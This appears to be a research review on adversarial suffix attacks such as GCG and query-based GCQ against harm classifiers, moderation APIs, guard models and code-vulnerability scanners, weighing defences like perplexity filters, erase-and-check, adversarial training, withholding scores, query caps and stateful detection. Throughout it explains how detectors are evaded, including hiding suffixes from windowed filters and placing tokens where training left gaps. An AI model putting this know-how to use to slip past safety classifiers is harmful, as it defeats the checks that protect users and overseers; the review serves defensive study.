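
A decisive experiment would use one set of harmful requests and one detector, with its threshold fixed in advance on harmless traffic. It would score each request once alone, once with a random suffix, and once with a suffix that GCG had found on a chat model. The random suffix would match the optimised one in length, measured in the detector's tokens.

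The change from the first score to the second is the effect of adding meaningless text. The change from the second to the third is the effect of optimising on the chat model. Suppose two detectors gave these log-odds of harm:

| Detector | Request alone | Random suffix | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Without the middle column, the test would show the same fall of 2.8 for both detectors. For detector A, 2.5 of that fall comes from merely adding text, a weakness the developer could probably fix by including noise in the training data. For detector B, 2.6 comes from the optimisation, so the suffix apparently exploits something the chat model and the detector have in common. Only the result for detector B would be evidence of transfer in the sense that matters here.

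The experiment would need several random suffixes for each request, because a single one might be unusually harmful or harmless. A shuffled copy of the GCG suffix would be an even closer control, because it contains the same tokens. Researchers should also report results separately for the suffixes that made the chat model comply, since a suffix from a failed search provides little evidence about transfer. They should also add the same suffixes to harmless requests to check whether the detector is flagging gibberish rather than harm.

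Kim, Derakhshan and Harris come closest to this design. They tested all three kinds of prompt, but their random and optimised suffixes differed in length and form, and they reported verdicts instead of scores. Ghosh and colleagues report only the third kind, as do Alshaalan and Rodrigues. Ahmed and colleagues probably report only the second.

### Perplexity filters

Meaningless text can mislead a harm classifier, but it is easy to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, by averaging the tokens' negative log-probabilities and exponentiating the result. A fluent sentence has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the previous ones. GCG's loss has no term for fluency, so its suffixes tend to have high perplexity.

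Suppose a request has 15 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, and a 20-token suffix has an average of 9. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20. With the suffix, the average rises to 6.4 and the perplexity to about 620. An attacker could hide the suffix by putting 300 tokens of ordinary text before it, which would bring the overall perplexity back down to about 29. A windowed filter prevents this by scoring short stretches of text separately. A window containing only suffix tokens would have a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt was.

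Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the basic and windowed perplexity filters on 20-token GCG suffixes that they had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They computed perplexity with each of five chat models and set each model's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so the filter flagged none of these requests. With suffixes added, the basic filter flagged 100% of the prompts on four models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter flagged every prompt.

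This experiment has a clear baseline, and the suffix made the prompts far easier to detect. A random suffix would presumably have had the same effect. A perplexity filter can't replace a harm classifier, because it passes every fluent harmful request and relies on the chat model to refuse it. The filter still helps against suffix attacks, because the chat model refuses the bare request and the filter flags the suffix that would overcome the refusal.

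The filters also wrongly flagged harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The basic filter flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a maximum of 16% when Guanaco computed the perplexity. Operators of harm classifiers aim for a false-positive rate of 1% or much less. Jain and colleagues considered blocking so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks instead.

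A false positive rate from one dataset may not hold on another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) benchmarked many defences on prompts that included GCG attacks computed against Vicuna-13B. It found that defences based on language models generally detected more attacks but also flagged more harmless prompts, and that the increase in false positives differed between datasets. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters copies of a prompt, did badly on two datasets of harmless prompts, although its original evaluation had shown no such problem.

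### Suffixes that read like language

An attacker who knows about the filter can add a perplexity term to GCG's loss. When Jain and colleagues tried this, they found it hard to optimise both terms at once. At a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed filter. At higher weights, the attack succeeded less often than the request without a suffix.

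At the same weight, suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded against the chat model 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5. They also passed a 10-token windowed filter more often, at 32% compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for 5. These results are for GCG as of 2023, and later attacks such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter are designed to write readable suffixes from the start.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their main benchmark to find out what signals such attacks leave for a detector. It has 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attacks, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts in several languages, chosen to have a similar range of perplexity to the fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt did no better than chance on this set, ranking a random attack above a random harmless prompt 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the chat model. The matching guaranteed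 this result, so it doesn't show how a filter would do on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model still ranked the attack higher 77% to 91% of the time, because even a fairly fluent suffix tends to contain a few improbable tokens.

Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it. Perplexity depends on how surprising the actual token was. A suffix can avoid surprising tokens and still leave the model unsure where the text is going. The detector works as follows:

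1. It computes the entropy at each token of the service's system prompt, and takes the median and a robust measure of spread as the baseline.
2. It converts the entropy at each token of the user's message into a score *Z*, the number of spreads above or below that median.
3. It keeps a running total, adding each *Z* in turn and resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

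If the request's tokens have scores of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, the total goes from 0.5 to 0 to 0.2. If every suffix token then scores 1.0, the total reaches 5.2 at the fifth one, which would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 5. The small increases add up even though no single token stands out, whereas ordinary text keeps returning the total to zero.

On Llama-2-7B, this detector had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. Across six chat models, its advantage ranged from almost nothing to 0.08. Most of the gain came from the running total, not from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same total to each token's negative log-probability, the F1 score on Llama-2-7B rose to 0.87.

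The entropy detector also lost its advantage over windowed perplexity when the threshold was set without any prompts from the attack being tested. On a smaller set with harmless prompts of similar perplexity, the entropy detector caught 84% of attacks but wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. The windowed perplexity filter caught 82% and wrongly flagged 37%.

These error rates are too high for blocking prompts on entropy alone, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard. On the stream of 17,297 prompts, this reduced the number that Llama Guard 1 had to check by 42% and lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82.

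Fluent suffixes might also do better than gibberish against Llama Guard. A readable suffix can give the request a harmless-looking context, as DrAttack and TAP do by rewriting the request. The 724 prompts included both kinds of suffix, so breaking down Llama Guard's misses by attack would be a first test of this.

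## Gradient search on a detector's own score

Most of the suffixes in the previous section came from searches that did not use the detector's score. An attacker who has the detector's weights can optimise against that score directly. They keep GCG's shortlists, random swaps and exact evaluations, but replace the likelihood objective with the detector objective. This returns the method to HotFlip's original task of changing a classifier's label. Researchers have tried it on harm classifiers, models that detect security flaws in code, and ordinary text classifiers of many sizes. It usually worked unless the developers had trained the classifier on such attacks.

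### Why a verdict is an easier target

To make a chat model comply, GCG has to make every token of the target string likely. If the model gives each token of a ten-token target a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of only 0.35. A guard model's verdict is often a single token, and the attacker only has to make "safe" more likely than "unsafe". At a threshold of 0.5, the search can therefore stop once the log-odds of harm fall below zero.

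The detector objective also measures the attacker's goal directly, since a score below the threshold is a successful evasion. The search can check for this at every step using numbers it has already computed. With a chat model, a low likelihood loss only suggests that the model will comply, so checking for success means generating a reply and judging it.

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues write in *Targeting Alignment* (2025) that any input that changes the label can satisfy a classification loss, whereas a target string represents only one way of complying.

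A detector's verdict can still be hard to change. If the detector gives a harmful text a 0.9999 probability of being harmful, the log-odds start at 9.2, and the attacker has to bring them down to zero while leaving the harmful text in place.

### A small classifier and a defence with a guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) reports an early attack of this kind on DistilBERT, a small encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned to classify prompts as safe or harmful. Before the attack, the classifier flagged all 120 harmful prompts in the test set. The researchers then used GCG to find suffixes that raised the logit of the safe class. Detection fell quickly as the suffixes got longer, and with 20 tokens the classifier passed every harmful prompt. The classifier was not a demanding test of the attack, because the researchers had only 400 other harmful prompts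 for training and validation.

They also proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. The classifier checks the full prompt and every shortened copy, and the defence flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If the attacker's suffix has no more than *d* tokens, one of the copies is the original request. The detection rate for these attacks therefore cannot fall below the classifier's rate on the same requests without suffixes, however the attacker found the suffix.

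The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than *d* tokens. The classifier also has to run up to *d* + 1 times per prompt, and a false alarm on any copy blocks a harmless prompt. With DistilBERT, the defence still passed more than 98% of harmless test prompts, but a false positive rate of even 1% is high for most services. The defence also becomes slow if it must cover attackers who can scatter tokens throughout the prompt. Allowing for four such tokens took 4.6 seconds per prompt, and allowing for six took 28 seconds.

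A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened copies, which is six copies when *d* is 20. It caught more than 90% of the GCG prompts. For a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 copies has the whole suffix removed, and the random sample includes that copy just 30% of the time. Most of the detections must therefore have come from copies that still contained part of the suffix, so these suffixes apparently stopped working when they lost some of their tokens. However, the researchers had optimised them against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker would search for a suffix that still worked when shortened, and the faster version isn't guaranteed to detect one.

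### The HarmBench classifier

Gao attacked a much larger detector, the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2. On 596 replies that people had labelled, the classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

The classifier resisted harmless wrappers around the harmful text but not gradient search. Its verdict changed under at least one of four wrappers in 3.4% of cases. Choosing among wrappers by score changed 1 of 15 verdicts, and GCG, the gradient search, changed 21 of 30 (95% confidence interval 54% to 86%).

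The four wrappers were an opening refusal, polite text before and after the reply, an educational framing and a fictional framing. They changed between 57% and 100% of the verdicts from three general-purpose chat models that Gao had instructed to act as judges, far more than they changed for the HarmBench classifier. The opening refusal alone changed 39% to 88% of the chat models' verdicts. A comparison based on wrappers would therefore have made the HarmBench classifier look very robust.

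For the GCG attack, Gao chose 30 replies to which the classifier had given a probability of harm above 0.9, and cut each to 200 tokens. The search tried 32 swaps per step and stopped when the probability fell below 0.5, or after 50 steps. Successful attacks took 21.4 steps on average, or about 685 evaluations, fewer than the original GCG setup uses in two steps.

The nine failures ended with probabilities of harm between 0.93 and 1.0, so the search had either succeeded fairly quickly or made almost no useful progress. Gao expects a larger budget to break more of the nine, which is plausible. But the Checkpoint-GCG experiments on prompt injection showed that a search can also stall because of where it starts, in which case extra steps help very little.

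To check that the replies were still harmful, two people labelled a sample of 80 whose verdicts the study's attacks had changed. They agreed on 75, and a review found that all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two of the disagreements, an opening refusal had misled an annotator too.

This small study, by a single author at the company Veyon Solutions, covers 30 cases and one classifier. The classifier ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which matched the benchmark's stored verdicts on 98.7% of replies. Gao did not test random suffixes of the same length, so the results don't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of adding gibberish. The wrappers are only a partial control because they are fluent text.

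The attack is also harder to use on a live service than on a benchmark. On a live service, the chat model writes the reply, and the suffix comes after the reply, so the attacker would have to make the model write the suffix too.

### One string against many code scanners

Gao searched for a new suffix for every reply, whereas Sun and colleagues looked for a single string that would get many inputs past a detector. They also tested whether the string worked on other detectors. Their detectors were language models that label a C or C++ function as vulnerable or benign. Some software teams use such models to check new code automatically before merging it, so an attacker would want the model to label a vulnerable function benign.

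An attacker can't add gibberish just anywhere in a program, because the result has to compile. Sun and colleagues therefore put the string in one of five places:

- a comment
- the name of a variable
- the name of an unused macro (a macro is a named piece of code that the compiler pastes in where the name appears)
- the condition of a disabled `#ifdef` block, which the compiler skips
- a branch of the program that never runs

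They optimised each string on ten vulnerable functions, maximising the average log-odds of "BENIGN" over "VULNERABLE" for up to 500 steps. They then tested it on those of 5,000 vulnerable functions that each detector had correctly flagged. In the table, an evasion counts if a string in any of the five places works, so the attacker might need five attempts.

| Detector | Flagged without attack | Evasion rate, strings from another model | Evasion rate, strings optimised on this detector |
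|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 99.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | – |

The strings in the third column all came from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the attacker applied them unchanged. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are closed models, so their evasion rates come entirely from transfer.

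Unlike Gao's study, this one includes a control that uses random tokens of the same length. In a comment, the transferred string evaded Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 91.5% of functions, compared with 13.2% for the random tokens, so optimisation clearly accounts for most of the evasion. The result is also good evidence of transfer between detectors, although these two come from the same family and do the same task. A suffix that GCG has optimised on a chat model's reply has neither advantage against a separate harm detector.

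Transfer was much weaker when the string had to be a variable name. The table shows the evasion rates on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for names optimised on different models.

| Model used for the search | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself | 92.6% |

Random renaming achieved evasion rates between 7% and 30%, depending on the detector, so names from the two smallest models were probably no better than random ones. The last row shows how much an attacker gains by searching with the detector's own weights, which takes about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor. On GPT-5-mini, using names found on the 32B model instead of the 14B model raised evasion only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

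Searching on the detector itself did not always give the best string. For CodeAstra, it raised the evasion rate for variable names from 4.7% with transferred strings to 85.4%, but lowered the rate for `#ifdef` strings from 42.6% to 16.6%. The search had therefore missed a better `#ifdef` string. Sun and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a poor local minimum. They also suggest that the transferred strings benefited from training on several models, but they name only one source model, so the first explanation is more convincing.

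The objective may have contributed to the problem. For a single text, minimising the log-odds *D* and minimising the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the safe label) come to the same thing. For several texts, the averages can disagree. Suppose that a search is working on two texts, and that the detector still flags the first but already passes the second:

| | *D*, first text | *D*, second text | Average *D* | Average cross-entropy |
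|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current string | 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.75 | 0.50 |
| Swap A | 0.5 | −6.0 | −2.75 | 0.49 |
| Swap B | −0.5 | −4.0 | −2.25 | 0.25 |

A search using the average log-odds would choose swap A, which makes the detector more confident about a text it already passes, while one using cross-entropy would choose swap B, which gets the first text past as well. Sun and colleagues used the average log-odds, so some of their searches may have kept optimising for functions that had already evaded detection.

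The evasion rates also come from tests on rather weak detectors. CodeAstra wrongly flagged 70% of 500 harmless functions and GPT-5-mini 54%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B missed more than three quarters of the vulnerable functions even without an attack. Most of the evasion rates come from a single run. When Sun and colleagues repeated the variable-name search three times on Llama 3.1, using a different set of ten functions each time, the evasion rate averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

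### Extracting a classifier from a chat model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attacked a classifier in order to break a chat model. They reason that a model trained to refuse harmful requests must contain something like a safety classifier, and that an attacker could approximate this classifier and search on it instead of on the whole model. Their method has three steps:

1. They keep only the first part of the chat model's stack of blocks, for example the first half, and take its activations at the last token of the prompt.
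2. They add a small linear layer that turns these activations into a score, and train it to predict whether the full model refuses. The labels are the model's own decisions, including its mistakes.
3. They run GCG on this surrogate classifier with a cross-entropy loss, and submit the resulting prompts to the full chat model.

The experiments covered five open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the best surrogates agreed well with the full model using only 20% of its blocks, with F1 scores above 80%. More than 90% of the suffixes that had broken Llama 2 also worked on its surrogates, but only when those surrogates used over half of the blocks. A surrogate can therefore match a model's decisions on ordinary prompts but poorly predict its behaviour under attack.

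Transferring suffixes from the surrogate to the full model often worked better than attacking the full model directly. Ordinary GCG broke Llama 2 on 22% of AdvBench requests, while suffixes found on a surrogate that used half of Llama 2 broke it on 70%. Attacking half a model also needs roughly half the memory. There was less room for improvement on the other models, where ordinary GCG already succeeded on 62% to 94% of requests.

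The 22% and 70% rates may not be directly comparable. When testing transfer from the full model to the surrogates, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted only prompts that had succeeded on the source. They describe the reverse experiment as symmetrical. If they used the same filter there, the 70% excludes suffixes that failed on the surrogate, while the 22% covers all requests. An attack also counted as successful if a refusal classifier did not label the reply a refusal, so neither rate measures how often Llama 2 gave harmful help.

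Still, a higher success rate would fit the earlier evidence that GCG's target string is stricter than necessary, since the surrogate attack has no target string.

The experiment provides little evidence about separate detectors. A surrogate shares its blocks with the chat model and is trained on that model's refusals, so transfer in both directions is expected. The result is more relevant to activation probes, which also use the chat model's activations.

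### Model size

The classifiers these researchers attacked differ in size, training and task, so their results can't show whether a larger detector would be safer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and several sizes of Qwen2.5 as classifiers, training each on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

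The tasks included spotting spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, and picking the more harmless of two conversations. None was the standard detector task of flagging a single harmful prompt. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to the wrong one, in either direction.

Howe and colleagues used GCG to add ten tokens to each text, trying 128 candidates per step. They ran only ten steps on the easier tasks and two (256 evaluations) on the harder ones, because a longer attack would have succeeded almost every time and hidden any differences between the models.

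Larger Pythia models resisted GCG better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

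Attacking a larger model takes more computation because each evaluation does. But the success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's compute budget for every model and attack the researchers tried, and they saw no sign of a model size at which the search stopped working.

### Adversarial training

Training on attacks helped far more than size alone. In adversarial training, the developer attacks their own classifier, adds the attacks to the training data with the correct labels, whether or not they succeeded, retrains the classifier, and repeats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this a standard but flawed defence.

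In each round of training, Howe and colleagues added 200 new GCG examples optimised against the current version of the classifier. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. The classifiers also resisted a stronger version of the attack than the one used in training.

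Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required more. Large models that started with an advantage over small ones kept it during training but did not widen it.

What the classifier learned depended on the attacks it had trained on:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | BEAST, a weaker suffix search that needs no gradients | Protection carried over for every model size |
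| Random suffix | GCG suffix | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, with less benefit for large ones |
| GCG suffix | GCG tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection, small models less |
| GCG suffix | GCG tokens at the start of the text | No model was reliably protected |

The classifier that Kim, Derakhshan and Harris trained on random noise performed well against ready-made GCG suffixes, but those suffixes came from searches on chat models. Judging by the second row, training on noise seems to give much weaker protection when the search uses the classifier's own score.

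The last row describes an easy way around a classifier trained on suffixes, which is to put the tokens first. Sun and colleagues saw a similar shift when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on attacks in all five places and then searched for new strings. The evasion rate fell from 99% to 0% for `#ifdef` strings and from 42% to 0.2% for comments, but rose from 43% to 90% for variable names. The share of flagged functions that stayed flagged under all five attacks increased only from 0.13% to 3.9%. Without any attack, the detector flagged 24.7% of vulnerable functions, down from 31.0%. Training had included variable names too, so training on an attack doesn't guarantee protection from it.

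Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker's computation had to grow with the square root of the defender's, a developer who used four times as much for training would only double the amount needed for an attack.

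This comparison covers how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each uses in total. The developer trains the detector once, while an attacker who optimises each text separately must run a new search every time, so a defence can be worthwhile even when the compute it needs grows faster. A universal string weakens this advantage because the attacker searches once and reuses the result.

Howe and colleagues also found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, and they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. This prediction extrapolates beyond 12 billion parameters from tasks such as spam detection, and it assumes that the attacker still uses GCG.

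## Search that sees only a detector's scores or verdicts

Many operators keep their detector's weights private, so an attacker can't compute the gradients used by the searches in the previous section. But an attacker who can submit texts and read the scores can still tell which of two suffixes works better, and GCG depends more on that comparison than on the gradient.

### Greedy Coordinate Query

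GCG uses the model's weights only to compute its gradient shortlist, because the exact evaluation that follows needs only the loss. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the exact evaluation and replaced the shortlist in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, which introduced the method as Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ).

In one version, the attacker runs a proxy model on their own hardware to compute the loss for a large batch of random single-token swaps, then submits only the most promising ones to the target. In the other version, the attacker has no proxy and submits random swaps directly.

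The proxy only has to discard bad swaps somewhat better than chance, because the attack uses the target's own loss to choose among the rest. The proxy therefore doesn't have to be a close copy of the target.

### How little the gradient adds

On Vicuna 7B, the gradient-free version needed about 30% fewer loss queries than the original GCG to reach the same success rate. This reduction can't be credited to removing the gradient alone, because Hayase and colleagues also changed how the search chooses positions. Instead of spreading its candidates over the whole suffix, the new version tries one swap at each position, then uses the rest of its queries at the position where the swap helped most.

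With both this change and the gradient, the search needed about half as many queries as the original. If the original takes 100 queries, the improved search takes about 50 with the gradient and 70 without it. Losing the gradient is therefore a small setback for the attacker, who needs about 40% more queries.

Direct measurements also show that the gradient signal is weak. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of 64 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual loss and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the comparison covered only shortlisted tokens, so the gradient could still help separate them from the rest of the vocabulary.

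In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a language model. The gradient's ranking was a poor predictor of whether a token swap would help, because helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across it, but the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the large improvements.

None of these experiments attacked a safety detector. But if detectors behave similarly, an operator who hides the weights and still returns precise scores makes the search only moderately harder.

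### Replaying a suffix compared with querying the target

Hayase and colleagues also tested plain transfer as a way to make a chat model output an exact harmful string. They optimised adversarial text on one model with GCG and replayed it on another. This produced 0% of the target strings in all four pairs of models, even when both were Vicuna models of different sizes.

Querying the target made a large difference. GCQ produced 38.8% of the strings with Vicuna 13B as the proxy and Vicuna 7B as the target. The rate was 79.1% when Vicuna 7B served as its own proxy, so a better proxy still helps a lot.

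The zeros are consistent with the transfer rates that Zou and colleagues found in 2023, because many different replies count as complying with a request and only one matches the exact string.

The team also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closed text-completion model, through OpenAI's API. GCQ produced 79.6% of the strings for no more than 10 cents each. Part of this success came from a carefully chosen starting prompt, which produced 28% of the strings immediately. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, only 2 of 20 searches succeeded within the budget.

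### Results on two older detectors

For the detector experiments, Hayase and colleagues added suffixes to the 574 harmful strings in AdvBench and used the version of GCQ without a proxy. Their first target was text-moderation-007, OpenAI's newest moderation model at the time, which returned a score and a flag for each category of harm. The search minimised the sum of the scores, and an attack succeeded if the model raised no flag. The search didn't need the thresholds for raising a flag, which OpenAI did not publish.

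The second target was the original Llama Guard 7B. The table counts individual texts, because one request to OpenAI could carry 32 of them.

| Detector | Suffix | Texts submitted | Passed with suffix | Estimated evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation-007 | 5 tokens, one per string | 320 | 83.8% | 75% |
| text-moderation-007 | 20 tokens, one per string | 320 | 91.4% | 87% |
| text-moderation-007 | 5 tokens, universal | 1,280,000 | 94.8% | 92% |
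| text-moderation-007 | 20 tokens, universal | 64,000 | 99.2% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 5 tokens, one per string | 320 | 59% | – |
| Llama Guard 7B | 20 tokens, one per string | 320 | 87% | – |

The published rates count as successes the 197 of 574 strings (34%) that OpenAI's model did not flag even without a suffix. The last column estimates the success rate on the remaining 66%, assuming that no suffix caused an unflagged string to be flagged and that the held-out strings had the same 34% baseline. This correction lowers the rates for the weaker attacks by several percentage points but hardly changes the rate for the 20-token universal suffix. Hayase and colleagues give no baseline for Llama Guard, so the corrected evasion rates for it could be well below 59% and 87%.

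The universal suffixes were found by searching on 20 strings, and the rates were measured on the other 554. The search for the 20-token suffix took 2,000 requests containing 64,000 texts in total, while a separate search for one string took 320 texts. An attacker with more than 200 strings to hide would therefore submit fewer texts by searching for a universal suffix.

Hayase and colleagues did not test a random suffix of the same length, so some of the evasion may come from diluting the harmful text, as in the earlier tests with random words. The suffixes also looked random enough that the researchers expected a perplexity filter to catch them.

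In all of these tests, the suffix only had to get a fixed string past the detector. No chat model had to act on the text, so the results don't show that one would have answered a request carrying the same suffix.

### Successors and a newer test

Both detectors are now out of date. OpenAI lists text-moderation-007 as deprecated and has replaced it with omni-moderation. OpenAI's announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, compares the two in 40 languages and reports an improvement in 98% of them.

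A detector that is more accurate on ordinary text isn't necessarily more resistant to search. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers accuracy and bias, with evaluations from September 2024, but lists no test against optimised text. The new model still returns a score for each category, but GCQ's results on its predecessor don't show how well it would resist such a search.

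*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, one of the later versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The model's weights are public, so a service that uses it unmodified gains little by hiding the score from users.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors of prompt injection, or hidden instructions, on tasks in which an AI agent uses tools. A language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, using the detector's confidence score and flag as feedback. This search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

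These attacks were readable text rather than token suffixes, so the result is better evidence about score feedback than about GCG's search method. How much the scores contributed is uncertain, because Nasr and colleagues report no run of the same search without them. People in an accompanying competition also beat every detector, and the main information they had was the agent's reasoning and actions.

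### Withholding scores

A small example shows how much scores help a search. Suppose a text has log-odds of harm of 4, the detector flags anything above zero, and random swaps change the log-odds by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 32 swaps will lower the log-odds by about 1.03 on average. An attacker who sees the scores can keep that swap and repeat the process. If later gains were as large as the first, the text would evade the detector after four rounds, or 128 queries.

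An attacker who sees only verdicts learns almost nothing from the same 32 swaps, because the detector flags all of them. A single swap would have to lower the log-odds by eight standard deviations to change the verdict, and the chance of that is less than one in a million billion.

Operators have reasons to return scores anyway. OpenAI suggests that developers use them for logging, routing and human review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model that returns its confidence in the main harm category, so that an application can block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. An operator can often support these uses by giving scores to the application but not to its end users. A public moderation service cannot restrict scores this way, because anyone can become a customer.

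Partial restrictions have made attacks more expensive without ending them. The example here involves a language model's probabilities rather than a detector's. Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning the log-probabilities that would have let an attacker score a target string directly. Hayase and colleagues could still reconstruct them, at a higher price, using the logit-adjustment setting that Verma and colleagues had pointed out. OpenAI closed that route in March 2024, leaving a method that the researchers expected to be significantly more expensive.

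The best evidence on search that sees only verdicts comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards. According to the paper, withholding scores blocks most earlier search algorithms, and random search fails even against basic classifiers.

But it did not stop AISI's own search, which used only verdicts. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both runs found text that also worked on harmful questions outside the search. Answers to these questions had an average rubric score of 25.5% for Anthropic, up from zero, and 75.6% for OpenAI.

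The first figure is about ten times the number of texts that GCQ needed for its 20-token universal suffix. That ratio doesn't measure the value of hiding scores, because UK AISI attacked much stronger detectors. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help.

A third option is to return scores but make them less useful to an attacker. Ordinary random variation is too small to do this. When Hayase and colleagues submitted one text to OpenAI's detector 1,000 times, the highest category score averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a non-random way to change what an attacker can infer from the scores. It reports lower success rates for four attack methods, no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and about 15%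 more inference time. These results come from the defence's developers, and attackers who adapt to a new defence often do better than its first evaluation suggests.

### Limiting queries and counting flags

AISI's searches cost only about $330 and $210, so a cap on queries would have hindered them much more than the expense did. With a cap of 1,000 texts a day, a single account would need almost two years to make 660,000 queries and 64 days to run GCQ's 20-token universal search.

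A cap does much less to stop a search for one string when the attacker can see scores. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, 320 texts were enough to get most strings past either detector, and an honest customer could easily send that many in an hour. The cap also has to count texts rather than requests, or an attacker who packs 32 texts into each request gets 32 times the allowance. These conclusions about caps are inferred from how success grew with the number of queries, since neither study tested one.

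Counting flags separates attackers from ordinary users better than counting queries. Suppose a chat service wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. A user who sends 1,000 harmless prompts gets one flag on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. A label-only search collects far more flags than that. AISI ran its search on accounts exempt from enforcement, and it thinks repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

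False positives aren't really independent, because a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger many flags for legitimate reasons. The approach also suits a chat service better than a public moderation service, whose honest customers routinely submit harmful text to have it checked. An attacker can also spread a search over several accounts, so the operator needs a way to link them.

### Watching for near-identical requests

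A defender can link queries by their content. Two swaps that GCQ tries on the same suffix produce queries that differ in at most two tokens. With a 15-token request and a 20-token suffix, the two queries share at least 33 of their 35 tokens.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks on image classifiers by looking for such sequences. A stateful defence stores past queries and measures how similar each new query is to them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the operator can reject the query or ban the account. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a later stateful defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

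Those results did not hold against attackers who knew about the defence. The 2019 paper found its method secure against attempts to disguise the sequence of queries, but *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a 2023 attack that bypassed earlier similarity detectors by adjusting its step size so that the queries looked less alike. Attackers cannot do exactly the same with text, because the smallest step is a whole token, but they may find other ways to vary the queries.

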